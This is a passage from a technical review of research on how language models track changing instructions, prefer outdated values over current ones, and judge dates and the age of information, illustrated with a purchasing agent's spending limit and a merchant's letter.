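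Yang's most striking result also comes from SEQUOR. Over 30 turns, the share of turns in which the original 32B model met every constraint fell by 32.5 points, while the trained model's share fell by only 3. Both figures come from the test set that Canaverde and colleagues call "tuples", in which the user states three constraints in the first turn and never changes them. The result is therefore good evidence that the trained model forgets less. It doesn't support Yang's explanation that the model copes better as the user edits the constraints, and it has no bearing on residue.

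*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the effect of abandoned content. Of its 273 conversations, 41 are about documents that go through several versions, where a user may drop the latest edits and return to an earlier draft. A model can lose the point for using the wrong version. In the tests of instruction retention, however, later messages never contradict the first. StateIF's 32B model scored 50.9% on MultiChallenge, while ImpRIF, a method that trains the same base model on complex single requests, scored 57.8%. The remaining two benchmarks, ComplexBench and FollowBench, contain single requests, so there is no earlier instruction to withdraw.

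Even a benchmark that removes instructions can miss a model still following them. In *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), simulated users add, modify and remove constraints, but the metrics count only how many of the current constraints a model satisfies.

So the reported gains measure compliance with instructions still in force, and Yang gives no residue rate before or after training. Yang also didn't train a version without the record or one without the residue penalty, so it isn't clear how much either contributes. ImpRIF's results suggest that much of the improvement doesn't depend on them. On SysBench's strictest metric, the original 32B model scored 50.4%, ImpRIF 69.2% and StateIF 75.3%, so ImpRIF, which trains on single requests, achieved about three-quarters of StateIF's gain.

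### Knowing the status and acting on it

Varshney and Yadav did measure residue directly. StateWise has a simpler record, which lists the rules in force and the rules that were withdrawn or replaced, but has no exceptions, conditions or expiry dates. A program scripts conversations of four to eight turns using 12 types of formatting rule, then computes the correct lists from the script. Another six types appear only in tests.

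An untrained model can't keep such a record just because a prompt tells it to. When Varshney and Yadav asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the two lists before each answer, the lists were correct in 0.3% of turns. The share of rules in force that the model followed also fell from 79% to 59%, and its relapse rate rose from 10.9% to 16.2%.

After its initial training, Llama could write the lists for familiar types of rule. Later training on pairs of its own answers mainly taught it to act on those lists. This later training cut relapses from 25.8% to 4.2%, while the share of correct lists fell only slightly, from 91.6% to 89.3%. Training on pairs with half of their labels swapped had no effect, so the improvement didn't come from extra training alone. These results give some reason to expect that StateIF, which also penalises residue directly, will reduce it.

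An early version trained to record only the rules in force relapsed about as often as one that also recorded withdrawn rules. The priming effect that Varshney and Yadav saw when a prompt named withdrawn rules may therefore not apply to a record that a model has learned to write itself.

A stricter measure counts a conversation as a success only if, in every turn, the model follows every rule in force and no withdrawn ones. On familiar rules, the success rate rose from about 27% to 55%. On the test set with new types of rule, it rose only from 29% to 37%, and the lists were correct in about half of the turns. An untrained model that received a correct list of the rules in force did about as well on this set, at 39%, but relapsed more often.

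The results held up fairly well on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose relapse rate fell from 23.0% to 14.4%. In a repeat of the Llama training, the rate fell from 12.4% to 9.7%, which could be chance. The training also reduced Llama's accuracy by the third turn from 40.0% to 33.6% in conversations where rules are only added. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones removed that loss and raised success on the new rule types to 41%, but the relapse rate rose to 15.2%, slightly above the original model's. The rules are all about formatting and the models are small, so it is unclear how well the method would work for spending limits or stronger models.

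### When the record is wrong

StateWise can take its correct lists from a script, but a real agent has to interpret what people write. StateIF leaves this to the instruction agent, which checks for contradictory active instructions, missed expiries and exceptions recorded as revocations, and tries again if it finds any. Yang gives no figure for how often the final record is still wrong. Mistakes would also affect training. If the instruction agent records "skip the second quotation this once" as a revocation, the reward penalises the model in later turns for attaching quotations the director still wants.

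Errors in a system's record matter more when the system enforces that record more strictly. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares agents guided by text (the raw transcript alone, an accurate checklist, or fresh directions each turn) with agents whose software blocks any action that violates the recorded state. The agents guided by text most often erred by repeating a completed step, and enforcement eliminated that error. But when the researchers corrupted the enforced record, agents succeeded less often the less accurate it was. The experiment enforced a record of task progress, but software that enforces instructions would depend on its record in the same way.

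Errors of this sort can go unnoticed for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded steps between the original mistake and the first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief about the task and passed it to another, which acted on it. In 90% of the runs of one system, Magentic-One, the agents had evidence that contradicted the mistake but did not use it.

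Whether an agent can recover from a wrong record of its instructions depends partly on what else it can read. StateIF's model still has the whole dialogue, so it could in principle notice the error. An agent that reads only a compiled specification, as in Zhu's method, cannot, because a rule wrongly marked as revoked is missing from the specification. Keeping the original message and its turn number with each instruction's status at least lets a person or a separate checker trace the mistake.

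When it is unclear whether an instruction still applies, a tracker should keep a restriction in force but treat a permission as ended until someone confirms it. If the purchasing agent can't tell whether the director meant "skip the quotation" as an exception or a revocation, treating it as an exception leads at worst to an unnecessary email. Wrongly leaving an approval active is more dangerous, because it lets the agent spend money that nobody has agreed to.

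## Why a model picks the old value when the new one is in view

With a record of which instructions are in force, the model doesn't have to work out which value is current. Without one, the purchasing agent has to pick the current 2,000-euro limit out of a conversation that also contains the old 5,000-euro limit. If it uses 5,000, it makes an old-value error, which means giving an earlier value of the right item instead of the current one.

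Language models find earlier text through attention. Each time the model writes a token, components called attention heads score how well every earlier position matches what is relevant to that step. Each head turns its scores into shares that add up to 100% and draws information from each position in proportion to its share. A larger share for the old limit therefore leaves less available for the new one.

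### Repeated updates and long contexts

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simple overwrite task. A prompt assigns a series of values to one variable, with unrelated lines in between, then asks for the current value. Control prompts are just as long but never reassign the variable. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was almost perfect on the controls. Its accuracy fell to 82% with two old values in the prompt, 62% with four and 45% with eight. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 gave an old value of the right variable and two copied some other value from the prompt. Length alone did not reduce accuracy, but it did when the prompt contained old values. With eight old values, accuracy was 51% in 20-line prompts and 38% in 80-line prompts.

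Larger models can handle more updates before they give an old value. With 64 old values in a 320-line prompt, GPT-4o gave an old value in 7 of 50 cases and answered every control correctly. In a separate test with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, had already found this weakness in a wide range of models. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 items, such as "visual art" and "tools", and asked for the last value of each. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. To rule out length as the cause, they kept the stream the same and varied how many items the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two items and scored below 5% with 46. An agent may therefore do better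 if it looks up its current settings one at a time instead of listing them all at once.

Telling the models to forget all previous updates to an item hardly helped. At 100 updates, it raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and the errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction. It worked better to insert an invented exchange in which the user asks for the current values and the assistant supplies them, so that the earlier updates look like a finished task. But this makes the model pay less attention to everything before the exchange, including, in a real conversation, instructions still in force.

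*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared 39 models and found that every one recalled an item's first value better than its latest. The gap was small for Claude 4.5 Opus and very large for OpenAI's o1. When models got the latest value wrong, 56.1% of the errors were earlier values of the same item, and most of the rest were missing answers. When there were few updates, the wrong values tended to come from early in the sequence. In the separate overwrite task, the most common error was the most recent old value, which made up 72 of 164 old-value answers when there were eight old values to choose from. The two tests differ in format, and neither supports a general rule about which old value a model will return.

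Repeated updates aren't always the main problem. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Guo and Guo (2026) gave models a log of grants, withdrawals and expiries and asked whether a service currently had permission to act. Raising the number of events about that permission from 3 to 17 made almost no difference to two Qwen models, but adding events about other permissions or lengthening the log clearly hurt their performance. One reason may be that grants and withdrawals alternate, so about half of the old entries agree with the right answer, whereas an old spending limit never does. Old statements that are wrong do matter. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing an unrelated statement with an obsolete one, without adding text, was enough to cause stale answers.

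Compressing a model can make old-value errors more frequent. Companies that run open models on their own hardware often store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, found that going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after 64 updates from 81.0% to 68.3%. Averaged over all their tests, the model's accuracy fell by only about one point, so an ordinary benchmark would not show the problem. The loss appeared with words, such as occupations and colours, but not with numbers.

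The uncompressed Qwen2.5-7B got 81% right after 64 updates in that test, but only 45% with eight old values in the overwrite task. Because the results depend so much on the set-up, we can't use them to predict how often a working agent would use the wrong limit.

### Reading a state and reconstructing it

Guo and colleagues also built a benchmark called CICM (Controlled In-Context Memory), which contains dialogues, decisions under changing constraints, and long operational logs. Strong models still fail on the logs. Each log tracks 16 slots that hold parcels or software builds. Over 2,048 operations, handoffs move the contents of two, three or four slots around in a cycle, and only committed operations on the production branch count. The model gets the starting contents, the rules and the whole log, but no tools, and must name the item that ends up in one slot.

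Given the log, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and 13 wrongly, and reached its output limit before answering the other nine. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given a snapshot of the final slot contents instead. Reading a current state is therefore a separate ability from reconstructing it from its history, and these models were reliable only at reading it.

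The logs are weaker evidence about old-value errors. All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an earlier occupant of the slot, but after 16 items have moved among 16 slots for so long, nearly all of them will have been in every slot, so almost any wrong answer would count as an old value. In one failure that Guo and colleagues checked line by line, Opus worked backwards correctly through 210 moves, then followed the wrong slot at operation 514. An agent with a code tool could avoid this kind of slip in a long calculation by writing a short program to replay the log.

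Opus also did worse when some operations took effect only after a later line confirmed them. It answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when the same operations took effect where they were written, though the difference could be due to chance.

Strong models had little trouble with the revisions in ordinary office work. In CICM's decision tasks, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 booked venues, caterers and meeting rooms under constraints that people had set, overridden and withdrawn in up to 96 messages. Each model chose the best available action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining answers were badly formatted, cut off or missing, and no usable answer followed an outdated constraint.

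Some models can handle longer histories than others. In Guo and Guo's access logs, Qwen2.5-14B was no better than chance after 256 events, while the much stronger gpt-oss-120b scored 95%. After 1,024 events, gpt-oss-120b scored 87% when it had to work from the history and 99% when it could read the current state.

Qwen interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 events correctly when shown one line at a time, so its difficulty was not in understanding them. Letting the model keep its own ledger and rewrite it every 16 events did not help. It dropped entries it judged inactive, could not restore them later, and again ended at chance. When software applied fixed rules to the model's line-by-line readings, Qwen answered 80% of the questions correctly from the resulting record. This is another reason to have software maintain the list of instructions in force and to keep tombstones in it.

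Jev, a model that picks an option in a single pass without writing out its reasoning, shows the same split on a smaller scale. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports that Jev found each update when asked about it, but started making mistakes about a user's current state once the answer depended on two updates. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 were earlier states of the same user.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this difficulty in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read facts from the internal activations of CodeLlama-13B. The model read sentences in which objects were put into boxes, removed or moved, followed by a question about one box. At that point the probes could read the contents of that box with nearly 90% accuracy, but could locate the mentioned objects across all the boxes less than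 30% of the time. The model apparently gathered the relevant statements only once the question appeared, and then had to combine them all at once, rather than keeping a running account as it read.

Written reasoning gives a model more steps in which to combine an earlier value with later updates. In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), an agent had to archive files without touching any that were locked. Messages announced that a file's lock had changed, but not whether it was now open or closed. When Qwen3-8B acted directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each action.

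The agent's earlier notes helped only while they were true. In 75 cases, the notes said a file was unlocked, but a later message locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted immediately, it moved the locked file 10 times without the notes and 31 times with them. Reasoning afresh before acting lowered the 31 to 21, which is still high. Reasoning doesn't help on every task. Wang and Sun found no benefit from it in three of the four pairs of models they compared.

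### What happens inside a model when it makes the error

Researchers need access to a model's internals to find out why it chooses an old value, so this evidence comes only from open models. The largest model in Guo and colleagues' study has 14 billion parameters, and the most detailed tests used only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. It is unknown whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8 goes wrong in the same way.

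A model can answer with an old value even when the current one is still recoverable from its final layer. Guo and colleagues tested whether models lose the new value before they answer, using 1,200 CICM dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music and ways of learning. They trained a probe on the model's final layer to identify which of 21 values was current, and scored it only on dialogues left out of training. When the model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3 to 6%. A probe can't show whether the model itself uses this information.

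The next measurement was how attention divides between old and current values just before the answer:

old-value share = *A*(old) / (*A*(old) + *A*(current))

*A*(old) is the total attention on all old values of the variable, and *A*(current) is the attention on its current value. In one head of Pythia-160M, for example, old values received 0.60 and the current value 0.40 when the model answered with an old value, so the share was 60%. When the model answered correctly, the current value received 0.75.

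Guo and colleagues use "attention drift" to mean attention that favours old values over the current one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher in failures than in correct answers, adjusted for length. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 1.2 points and could be zero, so drift by this measure does not explain Llama's errors. In five models, conflicting updates moved attention towards old values compared with equally long dialogues without a conflict. This happened even when the answers were right, so some drift is evidently harmless.

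Guo and colleagues tested whether attention causes the errors. They took 120 overwrite prompts that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and wrote a matching version of each that the model got right. The matching version had the same values in the same places, but its earlier assignments belonged to other variables, so nothing competed with the current value. They then copied one component of the model's computation at a time from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how much of the successful run's preference for the current answer this restored, from 0% for no effect to 100% for full recovery.

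Copying the activations of late layers restored 78% on average, while copying those of early and middle layers restored nothing, so the model seems to select a value late in its computation. A key is what attention matches against at each position. Copying the keys of the old assignments restored 49%, but copying the key of the current assignment made matters worse by 21%. The main problem in these prompts was that the old assignments matched the question too well.

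In Pythia-160M, which is small enough to test head by head, removing the attention heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of the model's old-value errors, compared with 9% for random heads from the same layers. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) examines successful updates in Gemma and Llama models and identifies a small group of heads that carries the updated item-value link to the answer.

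### When an old value comes up again

A model can register an update correctly and lose it later. In 82 of 121 failures that Guo and colleagues traced in Pythia-160M, the model still favoured the current value right after the update and switched away from it only after further text. Correcting the key of the update fixed 93% of failures when the question came immediately, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came between the update and the question.

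In half of the CICM dialogues, the user remarks shortly before the question that they are still thinking about the old value. Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value in 84.8% of these dialogues and 14.5% of the others. A person might also take that remark for a change of mind, so Guo and colleagues replaced it with a statement that the value was an earlier choice and no longer current. The rate fell to 25.5%, compared with 17.0% when they used neutral text instead.

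They also changed only the position of the same clearly worded statement. Qwen gave an old value in 14.8% of cases when the statement came 20 to 32 messages before the question, and in 36.7% when it came two to eight messages before. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either position. Putting a note such as "the 5,000-euro limit no longer applies" just before an order may therefore be harmful with a small model, because the wrong figure is then next to the decision.

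Qwen's accuracy on the dialogues with the clear statement also fell, from 62.5% to 39.2%, when the question explained the rule that later mentions of earlier choices are not updates, though the new question differed in other ways as well. Varshney and Yadav's list of withdrawn rules had a similar effect on Llama.

### How many weak competitors outweigh a strong one

Guo and colleagues use a model with a single attention layer to show how this can happen without any loss of information. It copies one value, and the probability of copying each is its share of attention. Suppose the current value scores *s* above each of *k* old values, which all have the same score. Attention turns a score into a share by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the score and dividing by the total, so the current value's share is

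*e*^*s* / (*e*^*s* + *k*)

For *s* = 2, *e*^*s* is about 7.39. Against eight old values, the current value gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 8), or 48%. Its share is still more than seven times that of each old value, but the old values together get 52%. The table illustrates the formula and contains no measurements.

| Old values (*k*) | Share of current value, *s* = 2 | Share of current value, *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
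| 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 8 | 48% | 87% |
| 64 | 10% | 46% |

The current value would need a lead of about 6.2 instead of 2 to keep its 88% share against 64 old values. A model could learn to widen the lead as updates accumulate, but the attention formula doesn't make it do so.

The formula comes close to some of the measured results. With *s* = 2, it gives 79%, 65% and 48% for two, four and eight old values, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 82%, 62% and 45% in the overwrite task. GPT-4o gave 43 correct answers out of 50 with 64 old values, which would correspond to a lead of about 6. Some of the agreement may be luck, since the formula treats all old values alike and Qwen favours the recent ones. Real models also have many layers, which can correct or distort what one head selects.

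The most recent value doesn't always get the highest attention score. Many models encode distance by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so the score can rise and fall with distance like a wave. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every ten positions. When the current value is one position back and the old value is five back, the odds are about six to one in favour of the current value. If five more tokens push both further back, the odds reverse, even though the values are still in the same order. Real models combine many such waves and can learn to recognise order by other means, so they could show this reversal but won't necessarily.

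### Redirecting attention to the current value

If attention to old values causes the errors, shifting it to the current value should correct them. Guo and colleagues shifted attention without retraining the models. In a few selected heads, at the last position before the answer, they added a number β to the attention scores of the current value and subtracted β from those of the old values, which raises the current value's lead by 2β. In the illustration with *s* = 2 and 64 old values, a β of about 2.1 would bring the current value's share from 10% back to 88%.

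The method chose β separately for each input in five models and used a fixed β for the two larger Qwen models. Guo and colleagues compared the method with a plain reminder, a message stating the current value that is placed before the question. The table gives accuracy on 960 test dialogues.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
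| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed β) | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed β) | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

In every model, at least 98% of the answers that were already right stayed right after the repair. Shifting attention between random positions had almost no effect, and shifting it towards the old values lowered accuracy in all seven models. These controls are good evidence that attention to those particular words affects the answer, even in Llama, where the old-value share had barely differed between right and wrong answers. The fixed version failed on the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-14B, correcting only 13 of 491 old-value errors. Guo and colleagues tested the repair only on direct questions about a single value, so its side effects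 on an agent that plans, writes or calls tools are unknown.

The method also needs the right answer before it starts. A parser finds the current and old values using a list of the possible variables and values and the sentence patterns that count as updates. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, this parser could answer the question itself. The method also requires 240 labelled dialogues to choose the heads and settings, and access to the model's internals, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't have. Software that already has the purchasing agent's limit could more easily check each order against it, or state it in a reminder. But a reminder alone is not safe with every model, since both Llama models still got about a third of the answers wrong when the current value was stated just before the question.

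## Judging dates, elapsed time and the age of information

In all the old-value errors above, a later message had replaced an earlier one. Text can also become outdated as time passes, even without a new message. To notice this, an agent needs to know today's date and the text's date, work out the time between them, and have some idea of how fast that kind of fact changes.

Suppose a timber merchant sends the furniture maker a letter on 18 February announcing a delivery policy "effective 1 March". The policy introduces a 40-euro charge for small orders, and the letter also mentions that oak is in stock. The purchasing agent reads the letter on 20 February and again on 20 April.

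| What the agent works out | On 20 February | On 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in the letter | Written 18 February, effective 1 March | The same |
| Time passed | Written 2 days ago, starts in 9 days | Written 61 days ago, started 50 days ago |
| Usual rate of change | Charges change about once a year, stock within weeks | The same |
| Conclusion | No charge yet; oak is probably in stock | The charge applies; ask about the oak again |

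If the policy gives no year, the agent also needs the date of the letter, since last year's copy would look the same.

### Finding the date and doing the arithmetic

A language model has no internal clock, so it has to get today's date from the prompt or a tool. Most models look it up when they need it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with a clock tool and a question whose answer depended on the date. Four of them called the clock in 157 of 168 replies when the user's message contained no date, but in only 30 of 168 when it did. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, called it once in 42 replies.

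Each of the same four models also correctly answered at least 69 of 70 simple date arithmetic questions, such as whether a given date had passed.

Clock times and working days are harder. On the night the clocks go forward, one minute after 1:59 is 3:00. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests such cases with 500 realistic questions. GPT-5-nano gave the exact answer to 73.2% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 57.8%, and four small open models to between 10% and 28%. Some of the errors were in formatting, and the score of one small model, Phi-4, rose from 28% to 45% when the prompt spelled out the required format. The test included no large frontier model. In an older test, *SPAN* (2025), models such as GPT-4o averaged 34.5% when converting dates between calendars. An agent that can run code can use a date library for these calculations.

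### Advice for an appointment that has passed

An agent can know the date and still ignore it. In the main experiment by Su and colleagues, a user books an appointment, such as a health check on 6 May, and the conversation includes notes on how to prepare. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. There is no record of whether the user went to the appointment. The researchers varied only the current date and how the model learned it.

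On the day before the appointment, all 40 replies in a matched comparison correctly treated it as upcoming. After the date had passed, 42 of the 92 replies where the model had checked the clock still treated the appointment as upcoming, as did 31 of the 32 where it had not.

Su and colleagues collected 346 later replies with visible reasoning. The reasoning in 342 of them included the fact that the appointment date had passed, but 116 of those 342 still treated the appointment as upcoming in the final answer. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning on 5 June included the fact that 6 May had passed, but its answer told the user to copy down the appointment details and try again tomorrow.

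More explicit information reduced the error. Each row of the table compares cases in which the model had only the clock tool with matched cases in which it also received the information listed.

| Extra information | Cases | Errors with clock tool only | Errors with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the user's message | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| A clock reading already in the conversation | 124 | 73 | 32 |
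| Both dates, and whether the appointment has passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

Software that handles the merchant's letter should therefore tell the agent that the policy has been in force since 1 March, rather than leave it to compare two dates. But removing this error exposed another, as the model sometimes wrote as if the user had attended an appointment when nobody had said so. A word search found wording associated with a completed appointment in 102 of the 189 replies where the model had the fullest information, but it also counted cautious phrases, so the figure overstates the problem.

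The error was no less common after a longer absence. When the conversation already contained a clock reading, the error occurred in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. Su and colleagues suggest that models interpret words like "tonight" and "tomorrow" in old notes relative to the day of the new question. They did not test this explanation, but an agent can easily write dates in its notes instead of such words.

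Not all current models fail this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted its own reasoning in 58 of 87 replies, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in none of its 84. The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and none of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Tests that give credit for noticing the date can miss this error. Su and colleagues report that TIMEBench, a set of 77 dialogue scenarios from *TIME* (2026), gives credit for awareness of time in either the reasoning or the reply. Many of the 116 contradictory answers would presumably pass under that rule.

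### Estimating how long a task has taken

Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic can judge elapsed time fairly well as long as the text contains clues. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three of them how long they had spent on tasks they had just finished. With the full record in view, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other time clues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and was about 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Most of the error for the two OpenAI models came from short science questions. Excluding those questions, all three models were off by a factor of 2 or less.

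This matters for compaction, because a summary that drops the timestamps leaves the agent to guess how old its information is.

The same agents were worse at predicting how long a task would take. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. An agent whose approval expires at five o'clock can't rely on its own forecast to know whether it will finish in time.

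### When to repeat a tool call

If the purchasing agent checked the merchant's stock this morning, it has to decide this afternoon whether to check again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this decision with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. The scenarios range from published regulations, which hardly change, to stock markets, which change within seconds. Each conversation ends with a question that an earlier tool result could answer. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the question, and asked people whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly preferred one option.

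The score is the average of how often a model calls the tool when people want a new call and how often it refrains when they don't. A model that always or never calls the tool gets 50%. The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with a timestamp on every message.

Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, whether or not people saw a need to. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, so they may have treated the number of messages as a sign of the information's age.

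A general reminder to consider the time elapsed had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Training on people's choices greatly improved open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

TicToc measures how well models agree with people's expectations, not whether the information had actually changed. Its models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fail at a different step. In the Qwen3 models that Cheng and colleagues examined, fewer than 4% of reasoning traces contained a timestamp. The 2026 models that Su and colleagues tested nearly always registered the date but sometimes failed to act on it, though the task they were given made the date much more prominent.

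The decision should be easier when a tool result states how long it is valid, as many download links and login tokens do. *ContractBench* (Wang, He et al., 2026) tested 38 models on 33 such tasks with a simulated clock. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 77.8%, but failures to copy a token exactly also lower the score, so it doesn't measure the handling of expiry times alone. When GPT-5.1 retried failed tasks with notes naming its mistakes, the notes helped with some copying errors but not with timing errors. Wang and colleagues recommend machine-readable expiry times and software that enforces waiting periods.

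### Predicting how long a fact will stay true

Most facts come without an expiry time, so someone has to estimate one. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small model to predict how long a statement would remain true. Their basic rule compares the predicted duration *d* with *m*, the time since the training data was collected. If *m* is greater than *d*, the system should distrust the answer. A more gradual version predicts a probability for each possible duration:

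adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(*d* ≥ *m*)

If a system is 90% confident that an answer was correct three years ago, and such facts have a 30% chance of lasting three years, its confidence that the answer is still correct falls to 27%.

Zhang and Choi tested this on 322 questions, about half of which had changed answers between 2018 and 2021. The average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.265 to 0.131 for one system and from 0.433 to 0.235 for another. The adjustment doesn't make the answers more accurate, but it can show when to look for a new one. A combined system consulted an updated Wikipedia 45.7% of the time, only when it estimated that the old answer had probably changed. It answered 20.5% of the questions correctly, while a system that always consulted Wikipedia answered 19.6% correctly. GPT-4, which had no such estimate, declined to answer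 79% of the questions whose answers had not changed.

The rule doesn't account for when a fact began. If the merchant revises its charges every March and the agent first reads them in February, the agent would expect them to last another year. The rule also doesn't account for later text that can change how long a statement holds, a problem that *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (Wenzel and Jatowt, 2024) addresses. For example, a message that the merchant is renegotiating its haulage contract should shorten how long the agent expects the delivery charge to last.

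More recent methods use data on how often values change. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) estimated separate lifetimes for different kinds of fact, using Wikipedia histories and simulated patient records. A record of a genetic mutation stays true for life, while a blood pressure reading may be out of date within hours. Reducing the weight of all facts at the same rate performed 18 times worse than ignoring age. An agent that trusts every old note less just because it is old may therefore do more harm than good.

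Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, used half-lives to decide when a system may reuse a stored answer from the web. They fetched the same pages repeatedly over a week and estimated the time *h* in which half of the content of each kind would change. For a stored answer of age *t*, the estimated risk is

P(stale) = 1 − 0.5^(1.5 × *t* / *h*)

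They use the factor 1.5 because they assume answers go stale faster than pages. The system reuses an answer only if the risk is at most 10%, which gives the maximum ages in the last column.

| Kind of question | Half-life | Maximum age for reuse |
|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days |
| Companies and policies | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| Finance and news | 15 hours | 91 minutes |
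| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes |

The half-life for history is only 22 days because any change to a page's main text counted. A language model judged 396 such changes and found that only 34.3% affected the answer. Even with these cautious limits, the system avoided 98% of web searches in a 24-hour test, and 3.3% of its reused results came from pages that had changed. That share fell to 0.1% in a version that also used the website and the wording of the question.

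Under a fixed half-life, an old fact is as likely to change tomorrow as a new one. Karhade found that values that had already lasted a long time were mostly less likely to change, except for chemotherapy drugs. A fixed half-life would therefore lead to too many checks of long-standing facts.

Refreshing each kind of data at a suitable rate reduces stale answers. In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) simulated a company whose licences, prices and contracts kept changing, and asked an agent 180 questions. They counted an error as stale only if the answer had been right when the system last fetched the data. After 28 days, 4 answers were stale when the system refreshed data daily, weekly or monthly depending on its kind, compared with 45 when it never refreshed.

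None of these methods can establish that an order has ended. Spending limits like the purchasing agent's may usually change once a year, but after thirteen months the limit is still in force unless the finance director has changed it. The agent can use the prediction only to decide when to ask whether the limit has changed.

### Answers from an older period of the training data

A model's training text also covers many years, so the model may have learned that one person runs a company and, from later text, that someone else does. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested whether a model that gives the older name hasn't learned the newer one or has learned it but ranks it lower. They collected 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024, in posts such as head of government, chief executive and football coach, and compared the probabilities that four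 small open models gave to the old and new names.

All four models preferred the old name in 53 to 54% of cases when the question had no date. The researchers then looked at cases where a model gave the new name a high enough probability to suggest that it had learned it. In 4 to 10% of these, the model switched from the old name to the new one when the question began with "As of" and a suitable date.

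Putting a date before the question recovered the new name in 61 to 81% of these conflicts, compared with 15 to 42% when the question asked for the most up-to-date fact. This may be because a year matches particular training text, while "current" could match text from any year. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) supports the part about years. It found that 18 models, on average, gave a fact the highest probability when the question named a year in which the fact was true.

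The recovery rates make dates look more effective than they are, because the researchers selected cases in which a differently worded date had already worked. Only 596 of the roughly 4,700 cases in which Llama-3.1-8B preferred the old name qualified as conflicts. In the rest, the model either showed too little knowledge of the new name or still preferred the old one when given a date.

Hossain and colleagues suspect that models favour older facts because they appear more often in the training data, but tested this only indirectly. They have better evidence about where in the model the preference takes effect. Copying the model's internal state at a single late layer from the dated question into the undated one changed the preferred name in 72 to 85% of conflicts. They could not reliably detect from the internal state which questions had a conflict, so a system can't add a date only where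 it is needed.

Giving the date every time is simpler and appears to carry little risk. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports a search for the system-prompt dates that most reduce a model's accuracy. The dates found caused statistically significant losses only in two Llama models, and all of the damaging dates were far outside 2024 to 2026. Even with the correct date, an agent needs a current document or tool result to learn what changed after its model was trained.

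## What retrieval-augmented models do with outdated documents

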